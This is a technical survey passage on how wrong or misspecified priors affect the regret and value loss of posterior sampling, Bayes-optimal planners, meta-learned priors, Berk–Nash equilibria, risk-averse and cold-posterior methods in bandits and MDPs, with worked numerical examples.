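Simchowitz and colleagues use essentially the safe-or-untried problem to show how quickly histories can diverge. Suppose the world is certain to be B, but the agent gives G a probability of 0.01. Posterior sampling then tries the bad action with probability 0.01 at each step until it has done so once. Over ten steps, it departs from the right behavior with probability 0.096, almost ten times the error in the prior. Yet each departure loses only 0.5, so the average loss is 0.048 and grows with H rather than H².

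For a loss of order H², one different action must change all later rewards. The paper's main lower bound does this with a bandit that has N ordinary arms (actions). One of these, the good arm, is chosen uniformly at random and pays almost 1, while the others pay almost nothing. There is also a special arm. With probability ε, it pays exactly 1 and is the best arm. Otherwise, it pays a tiny amount whose exact size identifies the good arm. Rewards have no noise, so a single pull of the special arm reveals which arm is best.

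The agent's wrong prior matches the right one except that the special arm never gives a reward of 1, so the total variation distance between the priors is ε. With the right prior, posterior sampling has probability ε at each step of drawing a world in which the special arm is best. It then pulls that arm, usually gets almost no reward, and learns from the reward which arm is good. From then on it earns almost 1 per step. With the wrong prior, it never draws such a world, so it never pulls the special arm and keeps guessing among the N ordinary ones.

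At step h, the right prior leads to this discovery with probability of about ε, and the discovery is worth H − h. The total advantage is therefore about

ε · [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] ≈ εH²/2.

For k-shot Thompson sampling, the chance per step is about kε, and the right prior's advantage is close to kH²ε/2. With one draw per step, 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and a million ordinary arms, the right prior earns about 4.8 more than the wrong one. The published upper bound on this difference is 20, and the halved bound is 10.

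The construction needs at least as many arms as steps, up to a constant. Simchowitz and colleagues explain in the published version that with fewer arms it would contradict known results, by which the regret of posterior sampling grows only like √(|A|H). When |A| exceeds H, that bound is larger than the total reward, so there is no contradiction. With few arms and a long horizon, the loss can't keep growing as the square of the horizon. The lower bound applies to a fixed horizon and an arbitrarily small error in the prior.

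### Why a Bayes-optimal planner loses less

A Bayes-optimal planner is not n-Monte Carlo for any n. In the ten-step problem, the threshold for trying the new action is 1/11, so the planner plays safe if its belief is 0.0908 and tries the new action if its belief is 0.0910. These beliefs differ by 0.0002 in total variation, but the actions differ with certainty, so n would have to be at least 5,000. The required n grows without bound as the two beliefs approach the threshold from either side.

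The planner's value loss is still at most 2Hε, by the argument with three brackets. Its action changes abruptly only where the old and new actions are almost equally good by its own estimate, so the bracket that compares the two policies under the agent's own belief is never positive. Posterior sampling doesn't maximize expected reward under its belief, so this bracket can be positive and large. In the constructed bandit, the agent's prior Q also implies that the special arm always reveals the good arm. Even in expectation under Q, posterior sampling earns about εH²/2 more with prior P than with prior Q, and this difference is almost the whole loss.

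A Bayes-optimal planner pulls the special arm at the first step under either prior, because giving up reward for one step lets it earn almost 1 at each of the other 99. The wrong prior can harm the planner only if the special arm gives a reward of 1, which has probability zero under that prior. With ε = 0.001, this happens with probability 0.001 and loses at most 99, so the expected loss is at most 0.099. The planner loses nothing if it repeats the arm that has just given 1. Posterior sampling with the right prior earns only about 5 in this problem, compared with about 99 for the planner, so it loses far more by not seeking information than the planner loses from the error in the prior.

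For 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, the bounds on the loss relative to the same method with the right prior are:

| Method | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal planning | 2Hε | 0.2 |
| Posterior sampling, one draw per ten steps | mHε with m = 10 | 1 |
| Posterior sampling, one draw per step | H²ε | 10 |
| Five-shot Thompson sampling | 5H²ε | 50 |

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

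An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from them, an approach called meta-learning. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new visitor leaves. That is too few to learn the visitor's taste from scratch, but the site can learn from earlier visitors which tastes are common.

In *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, Kveton, Konobeev, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) proposed Meta-TS, an algorithm that keeps a distribution over possible priors. At the start of each task, it draws one prior from that distribution and runs posterior sampling with it. Their analysis covers Gaussian bandits in which the actions' average rewards are independent with a known standard deviation σ₀, so only the prior means need to be learned. Their bound on the loss also contains H². Simchowitz and colleagues restate the bound with the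 error measured as |A| times the largest error in any prior mean, divided by σ₀.

Simchowitz and colleagues instead use TV, which is at most the Euclidean length of the error vector divided by σ₀. If six prior means are each off by 0.1 and σ₀ = 1, the first measure is 0.6 and TV is at most 0.245 (its actual value is about 0.10). The newer bound is always smaller by a factor of at least √|A|, and it also allows the actions to be correlated.

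Simchowitz and colleagues show, for two families of priors, how many tasks the agent needs to estimate the prior to within ε in TV, the distance used in the bound.

In one, each reward is 0 or 1 and each action's success probability has its own Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. The agent devotes an equal share of the tasks to each action and tries that action at least twice per task. One try isn't enough. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single try succeeds half the time, and the same holds if they cluster near 1/2 in a Beta(10, 10) distribution. Two tries both succeed with probability 0.333 in the first case and 0.262 in the second. The average number of successes and the average of its square together determine both parameters of the Beta distribution. The estimated prior is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ after

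C · |A|² · ln(|A|/δ) / ε² tasks,

where C depends on the true prior.

The other family has Gaussian rewards and a Gaussian prior with any correlations between actions. The agent takes two random actions at the start of each task, and the products of the two rewards show which actions tend to be good together. It needs C′ · (|A|⁴ + |A|³ ln(1/δ))/ε² tasks. The fourth power arises because the agent must estimate an entry for every pair of actions, and with six actions it tries any given ordered pair in only one task out of 36. If the correlations and variances are known, |A|² replaces |A|⁴. (The formula for this estimator in the paper's main text lacks a factor of ½ on the products. The version in the appendix for a known mean includes it.)

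Posterior sampling needs ε = L/(2H²) to guarantee a loss of at most L per task with rewards between 0 and 1, so the number of tasks required grows with H⁴/L². For six actions with Beta priors, ten steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 6.9 million times C tasks. The halved bound divides this by four. A Bayes-optimal planner that used the same estimated prior would need only ε = L/(2H), or about 69,000 times C tasks. The guarantee for posterior sampling therefore requires a hundred times as much data for the same loss, but the Bayes-optimal plan is much harder to compute.

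### Six actions and ten steps

The experiments in the 2021 paper suggest that far fewer tasks are enough in practice. In the main one, Simchowitz and colleagues used six actions and ten steps. Each action's average reward had a variance of 1 under the prior, with a mean of 0.5 for the first action, 0.1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest. The first three actions had correlations of 0.9 with one another, as did the last three. Every reward had noise with a variance of 1. Four versions of posterior sampling each went through 10,000 tasks, and the whole experiment was repeated 100 times:

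- one knew the true prior
- one assumed that all means were zero and all actions independent, and never revised this
- one learned the means but assumed independence, much like Meta-TS
- one learned both the means and the correlations

Both learners soon did better than the version with the fixed wrong prior. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the one that had learned the correlations was competitive with the version that knew the true prior. The one that learned only the means levelled off at much lower performance. The learning curves somewhat overstate how well both learners did, because each point uses the exploration length that turned out best. This does not affect the comparison after 5,000 tasks.

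The prior that ignores correlations is far from the true prior in total variation (TV) distance. The mean rewards of the second and third actions are within 0.72 of each other with probability 0.89 under the true prior and 0.39 under independence, so the TV distance is at least 0.50, which makes the H² bound useless. The loss occurs because an agent that assumes independence learns nothing about an action's neighbours from its reward, and it has only ten steps to test six actions. Under the true prior, if an action's first reward is 1 above expectation, the estimates for its two neighbours each rise by 0.45.

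In a second experiment, the reward depended on six features of each action, and each task had 20 steps. Posterior sampling with a learned prior again reached the performance of posterior sampling with the true prior.

A third experiment used 20 actions and 16 possible tasks, with noise-free rewards. Four of the tasks had probability 9/40 each, and the other twelve had probability 1/120 each. Each task had its own best action, and the four remaining actions gave low rewards but could quickly identify the task. Posterior sampling never tried those four because they weren't best for any task. The knowledge gradient algorithm tried one of them first, and with the true prior it did much better than any version of posterior sampling. With a wrong prior that made all 16 tasks equally likely, at a TV distance of 0.65 from the true prior, it still began with an identifying action, though not always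 the most useful one. After learning the prior from earlier tasks, it performed as well as the version given the true prior.

With the settings in that experiment, the knowledge gradient algorithm has n = 4,600. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, its published ten-step bound is 920,000 · ε, which is informative only if the prior is accurate to about 0.00001. A large n may only reflect a loose proof for a method that uses thousands of simulated draws, so it does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is fragile.

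### Estimating a density over MDPs

Simchowitz and colleagues warn that estimating a prior may be much harder for POMDPs than for bandits, even though their bound on the loss is the same for both. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022), Rimon, Tamar and Adler study how many training MDPs an agent needs to plan almost optimally for new ones from the same distribution. They estimate a probability density over MDPs from the training set, then train a history-dependent policy on MDPs drawn from that estimate.

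When the possible MDPs form a continuum, raw observed frequencies always have a TV distance of 1 from the true prior. A kernel density estimate avoids this by spreading the weight of each observed MDP over nearby MDPs. If d numbers describe an MDP and the true density has a bounded slope, the TV error falls roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of training MDPs.

An exact planner that uses this estimate loses at most 2H·TV. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 over ten steps, TV must be at most 0.05, which takes about 20^(d+2) training MDPs, ignoring constants. With one unknown number that is 8,000 MDPs, with two it is 160,000, and with ten it is 4 × 10¹⁵. Rimon and colleagues therefore reduce the dimension first, so that if the MDPs vary in only a few ways, their bounds depend on that small number instead of the number of states and actions. They also found that adding smoothing to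 VariBAD, an existing neural-network meta-learning algorithm, helped in practice.

### What a vague prior costs

An agent with no earlier tasks to learn from can choose a widely spread prior to avoid ruling anything out. In *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026) worked out how much regret such a prior adds when it is correct, that is, when the unknowns vary as much as the prior implies. In their problem, each action is a vector of length at most r in d dimensions. Its average reward is its dot product with an unknown vector θ, and each reward has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The prior for θ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ₀. Let s² be the sum of the variances in Σ₀, so s is roughly the typical length of θ.

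Ignoring logarithms, the Bayes regret of posterior sampling over T steps is at most of order

σd√T + d·r·s.

The second term is a one-time loss from learning roughly where θ lies. A bad action loses about r·s, and the agent has d directions to explore. Earlier bounds multiplied the spread of the prior by √T. With d = 10, r = σ = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 10 in every direction, s is about 31.6. Over 10,000 steps, the new expression gives about 1,000 + 316 = 1,316, and the older one gives about 31,600.

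To separate the terms, Zhu and colleagues sort the steps by how uncertain the agent is about the action it takes. When the posterior variance of that action's average reward is more than twice the noise variance, a single observation removes most of the uncertainty in that direction, so the total uncertainty over all such steps has a limit that doesn't depend on T. The remaining steps produce the usual √T term. They also prove that the one-time regret is unavoidable. If every direction has the same prior variance and is available as an action, any policy has a regret of at least a constant times d·r·s once T reaches d.

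They list the assumption of a correct prior as a limitation, and a vague prior is usually wrong. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the ten directions, but the agent assumes 10. Russo and Van Roy's density-ratio argument multiplies the regret bound by the largest ratio of the two densities, which is 10¹⁰ here. A rough calculation suggests a much smaller loss, something like 30 in total, however long the run. The agent spends its first ten steps or so on nearly unrelated directions and loses about 3 each time, because the true θ has a length of about 3. After that, its uncertainty is roughly what the correct prior would have given it at the start. No theorem in the paper confirms the estimate of 30.

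### Learning without having to explore

Posterior sampling has also reached problems with several agents. Cohen, He and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games*, study N players in continuous time. Player i controls a state X through an action α, and the state follows

dX = (AX − α) dt + σ dW,

where W is random noise. All the players share the same unknown matrix A. Each pays a quadratic cost that depends on its own action and on everyone's states, and wants to minimize its long-run average. Each sees only its own state, has a Gaussian prior over A, and from time to time draws a new A from its posterior and acts optimally for that draw.

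Cohen and colleagues prove that each player's Bayes regret is at most of order √(T log T), whatever the number of players, so the regret per unit of time goes to zero. They also prove that the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so a player who knows that the others use this algorithm can't lower its own long-run cost by using a different one.

This regret bound is an average over the prior, so it does not isolate the effect of a wrong prior. The state equation suggests that the effect is mild. Each player knows its own action and exactly how that action moves the state, so it can subtract that part. The remainder is AX plus noise, which is evidence about A. The noise keeps the state moving, so this evidence accumulates whatever the player does, unlike with the safe action that reveals nothing.

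In one dimension, let τ be the prior standard deviation of A, and suppose that σ = 1 and X² averages 1. After time t, the prior mean's weight in the posterior mean is about 1/(1 + τ²t). If τ = 1, an initial error of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.05 by t = 9 and 0.005 by t = 99. Near the optimum, the extra cost of a wrong action is proportional to the square of the error, so the total extra cost from a wrong prior mean stays bounded, provided that early mistakes don't make the state diverge.

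A wrong prior mean causes more loss here when the prior is also overconfident. If τ = 0.1, the prior mean still has half the weight at t = 100, and its weight doesn't fall to 1% until t = 9,900. The players' long-run average costs would not change, because a finite total loss averages to zero over unlimited time.

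## 2021 to 2026: when every hypothesis is wrong

The players in that game can recover from a wrong prior because their hypotheses include the true matrix. If all of an agent's hypotheses omit part of the true environment, the finite-horizon kernel bounds soon exceed the total reward as the agent keeps running. Berk's theorem says that the posterior settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth, but it covers only data that the observer doesn't influence. An agent's actions affect what it sees and therefore which wrong hypothesis fits best, and that hypothesis then determines the agent's next actions.

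### Where the loop comes to rest

Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, studied the steady states of this loop, which they call Berk–Nash equilibria. Let m(s, a) be the share of steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Let T be the true kernel and T_θ the kernel under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is its average prediction error over the situations the agent actually meets:

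K(m, θ) = Σ m(s, a) · KL(T(· | s, a), T_θ(· | s, a)).

An equilibrium consists of the shares m and a belief that meet three conditions:

- the belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit
- every action the agent takes is optimal for the average kernel under that belief, held fixed
- under the true kernel, those actions reproduce the same share of time in each state

With finitely many states and actions, a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists under mild conditions, mainly that the hypotheses don't rule out transitions that can happen. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) studies existence with infinitely many states and actions, which many economic applications need.

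The misfit gives no weight to actions the agent never takes, so any belief about them can persist. The agent in world G that gives G a probability of 0.08 and plays safe is therefore in equilibrium, with a misfit of zero. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every equilibrium is optimal if the hypotheses include the truth and the data would identify it whatever the agent did.

### A constant loss per step

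One of their examples is a task that an agent repeats with high or low effort. Each success earns a reward of 1. High effort always succeeds but carries a penalty of 0.4, so its net reward is 0.6. Low effort has no penalty, but its chance of success depends on the previous result, say 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The best policy is low effort after a success and high effort after a failure. Under this policy, 10 steps in 11 end in success and 1 step in 11 uses high effort, so the average reward is 0.909 − 0.4 × 0.091 = 0.873.

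The agent assumes that low effort has the same chance of success θ at every step, learns θ from experience, and prefers low effort if θ is above 0.6. In fact, low effort succeeds with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. If the agent mostly works hard, nearly every step follows a success, so its occasional low effort succeeds about 90% of the time and it comes to prefer low effort. If it never works hard, failures tend to follow failures and low effort succeeds only half the time, so it comes to prefer hard work. The agent is indifferent when it chooses low effort at 93.75% of steps, because the previous result is then a success 62.5% of the time and low effort succeeds with probability 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6.

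The agent earns 0.6 per step, which is 0.273 less than the best policy, a loss of about 273 over 1,000 steps. Its average reward exactly matches its forecast. The order of successes and failures would reveal the mistake, but the order is irrelevant under all of its hypotheses.

This equilibrium assumes that the agent occasionally tries low effort whatever it believes. Without such trials, the agent can also settle on high effort forever, because it learns nothing about θ from high effort. It then earns 0.6 and loses 0.273, as before.

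The equilibrium conditions put no useful limit on the size of the loss. Write q for the chance that low effort succeeds after a success, and c for the cost of high effort. In the mixed equilibrium, the loss per step is

(q + c − 1)/(2 − q).

With c = 0.4, the loss is 0.007 when q = 0.61. If q is 0.99 and low effort succeeds only 1% of the time after a failure, the loss is 0.39. Finding the loss in a given problem means solving for the equilibrium and comparing it with the optimum, which requires the true kernel.

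The same calculation applies when the model has the wrong functional form. Suppose a producer earns ln x from using x units of input, at a total cost that averages x², but assumes that every unit costs the same. It averages the unit costs it has paid and treats the result as the cost of one more unit, but one more unit costs twice that much. It settles at x = 1 instead of the best choice, x = 0.71, and loses 0.15 per period.

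### What the equilibrium leaves out

Esponda and Pouzo show that if the agent's behavior settles, it settles on an equilibrium, provided that the fitted hypotheses agree about everything the agent observes and one further condition holds. The further condition holds, for example, if the agent believes the current state doesn't affect the next one, as in the effort task. They don't prove that behavior settles.

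They also give a counterexample in which the hypotheses include the truth. An unknown θ is either 0 or 1. One action can lead to an investment opportunity only if θ = 1, but the investment pays off only if θ = 0. A Bayesian agent sees that reaching the opportunity would prove the investment worthless, so it can rationally stay with a safe action forever. The equilibrium conditions, however, hold the belief fixed. At a belief of 1/2, the investment then seems to pay off half the time, so the safe behavior no longer counts as optimal. The equilibrium concept therefore excludes a steady state that a Bayesian agent can reach. Esponda and Pouzo conclude that the concept is of limited use where an agent can learn about an action only by taking it, unless the agent thinks the problem has no dynamics.

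### Posterior sampling between two wrong hypotheses

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied how posterior sampling behaves in the long run when every hypothesis is wrong. Their main results are for a two-armed bandit with two hypotheses.

Suppose hypothesis L says that the left arm pays 1 on average and the right arm 0, while hypothesis R says the reverse. Rewards have Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Each pull of the left arm changes the log-odds of L by the arm's true average minus 0.5, in expectation. Each pull of the right arm changes them by 0.5 minus that arm's true average. The signs of these two numbers determine the outcome:

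| True averages (left, right) | Pulling left favors | Pulling right favors | Long-run behavior | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | L | L | always left | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | L | R | one arm forever, selected by chance | 0 or 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.1 | R | L | never settles, left at 80% of steps | 0.06 |

When the true average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, each arm yields enough reward to support the hypothesis under which it is the better choice. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. The prior and the random early rewards determine which arm the agent settles on, and both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria.

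With 0.4 and 0.1, each arm does worse than expected, so pulling it supports the rival hypothesis. In this self-defeating case, the posterior keeps moving between the two hypotheses however much data the agent collects. The agent pulls left 80% of the time because the log-odds can't drift in the long run. A left pull lowers them by 0.1 on average and a right pull raises them by 0.4, so left pulls must be four times as frequent. Dai and colleagues place this case outside the equilibrium framework because the belief never settles. But the 80–20 split is a mixed equilibrium in Esponda and Pouzo's sense, because at those frequencies both hypotheses fit equally well and an agent with a fixed belief of 1/2 is indifferent between the arms.

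When one hypothesis fits better on both arms, as in the first row, the posterior converges to it. The paper's summary lists zero average regret for this case, but that is correct only if the better arm also has the higher average under that hypothesis. Suppose the true averages are 0.5 for the left arm and 0.6 for the right. Under one hypothesis they are 0.6 and 0.5, and under the other they are 0.3 and 0.9. The first is closer on both arms, so the agent eventually pulls only the left arm and loses an average of 0.1 per step, even though the right arm is better under the hypothesis it discarded.

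Dai and colleagues apply the analysis to a seller who misjudges how strongly demand reacts to price. Suppose true demand is 7.5 − 2p plus noise, but the seller considers only two hypotheses, 6 − p and 4 − p, under which the best prices are 3 and 2. At a price of 3, demand averages 1.5, which is closer to the second hypothesis's prediction of 1 than to the first's prediction of 3. At a price of 2, demand averages 3.5, which is closer to the first hypothesis's prediction of 4 than to the second's prediction of 2. Sales at each price therefore favor the hypothesis under which the other price is best, and the seller charges each price half the time. Revenue averages 5.75, although a constant price of 2 would bring in 7. A seller who overestimates the reaction to price can't enter this cycle, but may settle permanently on the worse price.

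All M hypotheses can keep non-negligible posterior probability only if some mixture of their recommended actions produces no drift in the log-odds. If the drifts pointed in random directions, this would happen with probability 2^(1−M), or 1 in 512 for ten hypotheses. Most hypotheses in a large set should therefore end up with negligible probability. The paper's conditions for several hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary, and all its results concern bandits, where actions don't change a physical state.

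### Planning for the worse part of the posterior

One proposed remedy is to plan cautiously by replacing the average over the posterior in the Bellman equation with a risk measure, as Lin and Zhou (2023) do in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Lin and Zhou present this approach as a compromise between ordinary Bayesian planning and robust planning, which optimizes for the worst kernel in a set and which they consider too conservative.

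Caution can reduce reward when the prior is right. In the ten-step problem with the safe and the untried action, an agent that plans for the worse half of its posterior takes the untried action only if it gives world G a probability of at least 6/11, about 0.545, compared with 1/11 for an ordinary Bayesian planner. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent knows it, the cautious agent plays safe, learns nothing that would make it less cautious, and loses 2.25 of the 7.25 it could have earned.

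Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add a second risk measure for the randomness of the outcomes themselves. Their agent alternates between updating its posterior and solving the Bellman equation for the current one. They bound its loss for any posterior, including one that excludes the truth. When the agent cares about expected cost and costs lie between 0 and 1, the bound in terms of TV is

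4/(1 − γ)² · D,

where D applies the agent's risk measure to the TV between a kernel drawn from the posterior and the true one, at the worst state and action. If every draw is off by 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4. The simulation lemma gives 1.8 for an ordinary planner with a single kernel that is equally wrong, so on this evidence caution earns no better guarantee.

Their convergence theorem requires a prior with positive density on every possible kernel, so it doesn't cover an agent whose hypotheses leave out the true kernel. The theorem also requires the agent to keep taking random actions at some minimum rate, which lowers its reward indefinitely. The earlier method in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) takes the policy that gathers the data as given, so it doesn't address exploration.

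Han and colleagues' guarantee requires a lot of data. Consider an example with ten states, γ = 0.9 and costs up to 1, in which the agent visits every state–action pair with probability at least 0.01 per step. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, their formula requires about 1.3 billion steps if the agent plans without caution and 5.1 billion if it plans for the worse half of its posterior. Planning for the worst tenth requires 100 times as many steps as planning without caution.

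When the hypotheses do include the truth, a cautious planner underestimates a policy's value by less as data accumulates. Wang and Zhou (2025) calculate the size of this underestimate in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Planning for the worse half of the posterior lowers the estimate of the next state's value by about 0.80 posterior standard deviations, and planning for the worst tenth lowers it by about 1.75. The standard deviation shrinks as 1/√N with N observations, so a hundred times as much data makes the underestimate ten times smaller. They also prove that their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The algorithm explores because it plans from a limited number of random draws from the posterior.

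This fading caution, which Wang and Zhou count as an advantage, leaves the agent unprotected when every hypothesis is wrong. The posterior still narrows, and a risk measure applied to a single hypothesis is just that hypothesis's forecast. In the effort task, a cautious agent's belief also converges to θ = 0.6, and its loss per step approaches the same 0.273. These methods protect an agent from uncertainty represented in its posterior, and none remains once the posterior has settled on a wrong hypothesis.

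### Cold posteriors

Another remedy is to temper the posterior by raising each hypothesis's posterior probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated than the one given by Bayes' rule.

For a finite set of hypotheses, tempering multiplies all log-odds by 1/T. On a fixed stream of data, this changes how quickly the posterior concentrates on a hypothesis, but not which one. Tempering doesn't help in the self-defeating bandit above either, because it multiplies both drifts by the same factor. At any temperature above zero, the agent still pulls the left arm on 80% of steps and loses 0.06 per step.

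Cooling can also hurt an agent whose prior is right. At T = 1/2, a correct belief of 0.12 in world G becomes 0.018. This is below the threshold of 1/11, so the agent plays safe and loses 0.16.

The case for cold posteriors comes from experiments with neural networks. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested them in *Priors Matter* using deep Q-learning, where a network estimates the total future reward of each action. Their Bayesian version keeps a posterior over the network's weights, draws one network at a time and acts on its estimates. The posterior describes value estimates instead of candidate MDPs. It uses a Gaussian prior for the weights and assumes that the network's one-step prediction errors are Gaussian.

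On four small Atari-style games, with 50 runs each, lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on the game for which the settings had been tuned at T = 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, a group of networks at T = 0, each trained to find only the most probable weights, also beat the full posterior. This is surprising because overconfidence should discourage exploration.

Better priors removed much of the advantage of cooling. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and switching to the heavier-tailed Laplace prior raised scores at T = 1. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks raised scores further and nearly closed the gap to T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither prior had much effect at T = 0.

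Van der Vaart and colleagues found that prediction errors differed significantly from a Gaussian in every environment they tested. They then corrected the error model by giving the agent an error distribution fitted to each game in advance. T = 1 now beat T = 0 in three games, but the agent learned nothing in the fourth, and scores were well below those with the improved prior alone. They suggest that the fitted distribution is too sharply peaked to train a network on. A more accurate belief can produce a worse agent when the same formula also guides training.

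None of these experiments comes with a bound on the loss. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that misspecification alone doesn't explain why cooling helps. A misspecified model can fit the data too closely or too loosely, and cooling improves predictions only when the fit is too loose.

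## 2024 to 2026: bounds based on prediction error

Nearly all the bounds described so far depend on the distance between the agent's belief and the truth, which the agent doesn't know. Since 2024, several papers have replaced that distance with the error of the agent's predictions. Part of that error can be measured from data.

### From lost reward to prediction error

For a fixed policy π, let P^π and Q^π be the distributions over histories of H steps under the truth and under the agent's belief. Total reward lies between 0 and H, so

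|V(π; P) − V(π; Q)| ≤ H · TV(P^π, Q^π) ≤ H · √(KL(P^π ‖ Q^π)/2),

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality.

As in the derivation of the grain-of-truth bound, the KL divergence is a sum over the steps. The probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel, because both distributions use the same policy:

K(π) = KL(P^π ‖ Q^π) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_H].

KL_t is again the error of the agent's forecast at step t, and the average is over histories that π produces in the true environment. Let π* be the best policy for the truth and π_Q the policy planned from the belief. The two outer brackets of the value loss then give

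loss ≤ H · [√(K(π*)/2) + √(K(π_Q)/2)].

The square roots are necessary. In the earlier problem with two doors, where the agent thinks the reward is equally likely to be behind either door and the true odds are 60 to 40, K is 0.0201 for both policies. The bound on the loss over ten steps is 2.007, and the actual loss is 2.

Errors at different steps add up inside the root, which changes how the bound grows with the horizon. If every one-step KL error is at most κ, the loss over H steps is at most H√(2Hκ). For κ = 0.0002 and 100 steps, this bound is 20. Pinsker's inequality converts the same κ into a TV error of 0.01, for which the simulation lemma gives a bound of 99. The KL bound can be the looser of the two when the model is wrong about rare events. For example, suppose the machine never breaks under setting A and breaks with probability 0.02 under B, while the model predicts a probability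 of 0.01 for both. The TV error is again 0.01, but the KL error under A is 0.01005 per step, about fifty times larger than κ. Over ten steps, the KL bound is 3.4 and the simulation lemma's is 0.9.

### What a wrong prior adds to the prediction error

In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) score a learner by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Part of this loss comes from randomness in the data and can't be reduced. The rest is the expected KL divergence between the forecast of someone who knows the data source and the learner's forecast. K is the sum of these divergences.

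For a learner with the right prior, the total reducible error equals the mutual information between the unknown θ and the data. If θ has a standard Gaussian prior and each observation is θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the total after n observations is ½ ln(1 + n), or 3.45 for n = 1,000.

Their chapter on misspecification covers learners who apply Bayes' rule to a wrong prior, including linear regression with a wrong prior mean or a missing feature. The general effect of a wrong prior follows from one line of algebra. Let m_P and m_Q be the distributions of the whole data sequence under the true prior P and the learner's prior Q. Splitting ln(P_θ/m_Q) into ln(P_θ/m_P) + ln(m_P/m_Q) and averaging gives

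total error = mutual information + KL(m_P ‖ m_Q).

The second term is the error added by the wrong prior. It never exceeds KL(P ‖ Q), however long the sequence. When the true prior puts all its weight on one world, this limit equals the ln(1/w) in the grain-of-truth bound. In the Gaussian case, if the learner's prior has the right variance but a mean of 3 instead of 0, the wrong mean adds 4.5 · n/(n + 1) to the total after n observations. This approaches 4.5, and half of that comes from the first observation.

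Jeon and Van Roy apply their theory to a learner whose prior covers only neural networks of limited width, while the data come from an infinitely wide one. As the computing budget grows, the best network size and the best dataset size for that budget grow in proportion to each other, up to logarithmic factors. Their learner only predicts, so the problem of untried actions doesn't arise.

### Regret from a sequence model's log loss

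Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, extend the argument to bandits. Their agent chooses from a set A of actions over H periods and has some information about each action in advance, such as the headline of a news article it might recommend. It uses a sequence model, trained on earlier tasks, instead of an explicit prior over worlds. The model predicts an action's next outcome from the advance information and the outcomes seen so far.

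To choose an action, the agent fills in a table with a row for each action and a column for each period. It draws the entries it hasn't observed from the sequence model one at a time, each conditional on the ones before. It then takes the action whose row has the highest average and discards the table. If the sequence model is exact, this procedure is posterior sampling.

The model has to predict whole sequences accurately. In the problem with the safe and the untried action, suppose a model predicts that each use of the untried action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.12, independently of earlier uses. Its forecast for the first use is perfect, but the first outcome actually determines all the later ones, so the model's total KL error over ten uses is 9 × 0.367 = 3.3. An agent planning with this model would see no value in trying the action once to learn about it.

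Let L be the model's excess log loss on one action, meaning its expected log loss over a full row of H outcomes minus the log loss of the true distribution. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any policy,

true regret per period ≤ regret per period in tasks simulated from the model + √(|A| · L/2).

Their proof draws all the outcomes in advance and lets the k-th use of an action reveal the k-th entry in its row. Regret is then a fixed function of the table, the advance information and the agent's own random choices. Only the table has a different distribution in the simulation. The rows are independent, so the KL divergence between true and simulated tables is |A| · L, and Pinsker's inequality does the rest. (The proof takes regret per period to lie between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best single action in hindsight, which a lucky sequence of switches can beat, so regret can be negative.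 Doubling the penalty is enough to cover this.)

Their version of posterior sampling has a regret of at most √(|A| ln|A|/(2H)) per period in simulated tasks. The same KL divergence bounds K(π) for every policy, so a Bayes-optimal planner that used the model would have a value loss of at most 2H√(|A| · L/2).

If the true and assumed models differ only in the prior for each action's average reward, L is at most the KL divergence between the two priors for one action. For example, the priors (0.12, 0.88) and (0.08, 0.92) have a divergence of 0.0095, which gives a penalty of 0.17 per period with six actions. The total penalty therefore grows linearly with H, while the H²ε bound on posterior sampling grows quadratically. The two results don't conflict, because the problem that attains H² needs about as many actions as periods, which makes the term √(|A| ln|A|/(2H)) greater than 1 for any long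 task.

Cai and colleagues stress that their bound has no factor for the mismatch between the training data and the data the agent collects by acting. It needs none because they define L over a full row of outcomes for a typical action, including actions the agent will never take, so the training data must contain such rows. Such rows are enough in a bandit, where an action's outcomes don't depend on earlier actions, but in an MDP earlier actions determine the states in which the agent makes each choice.

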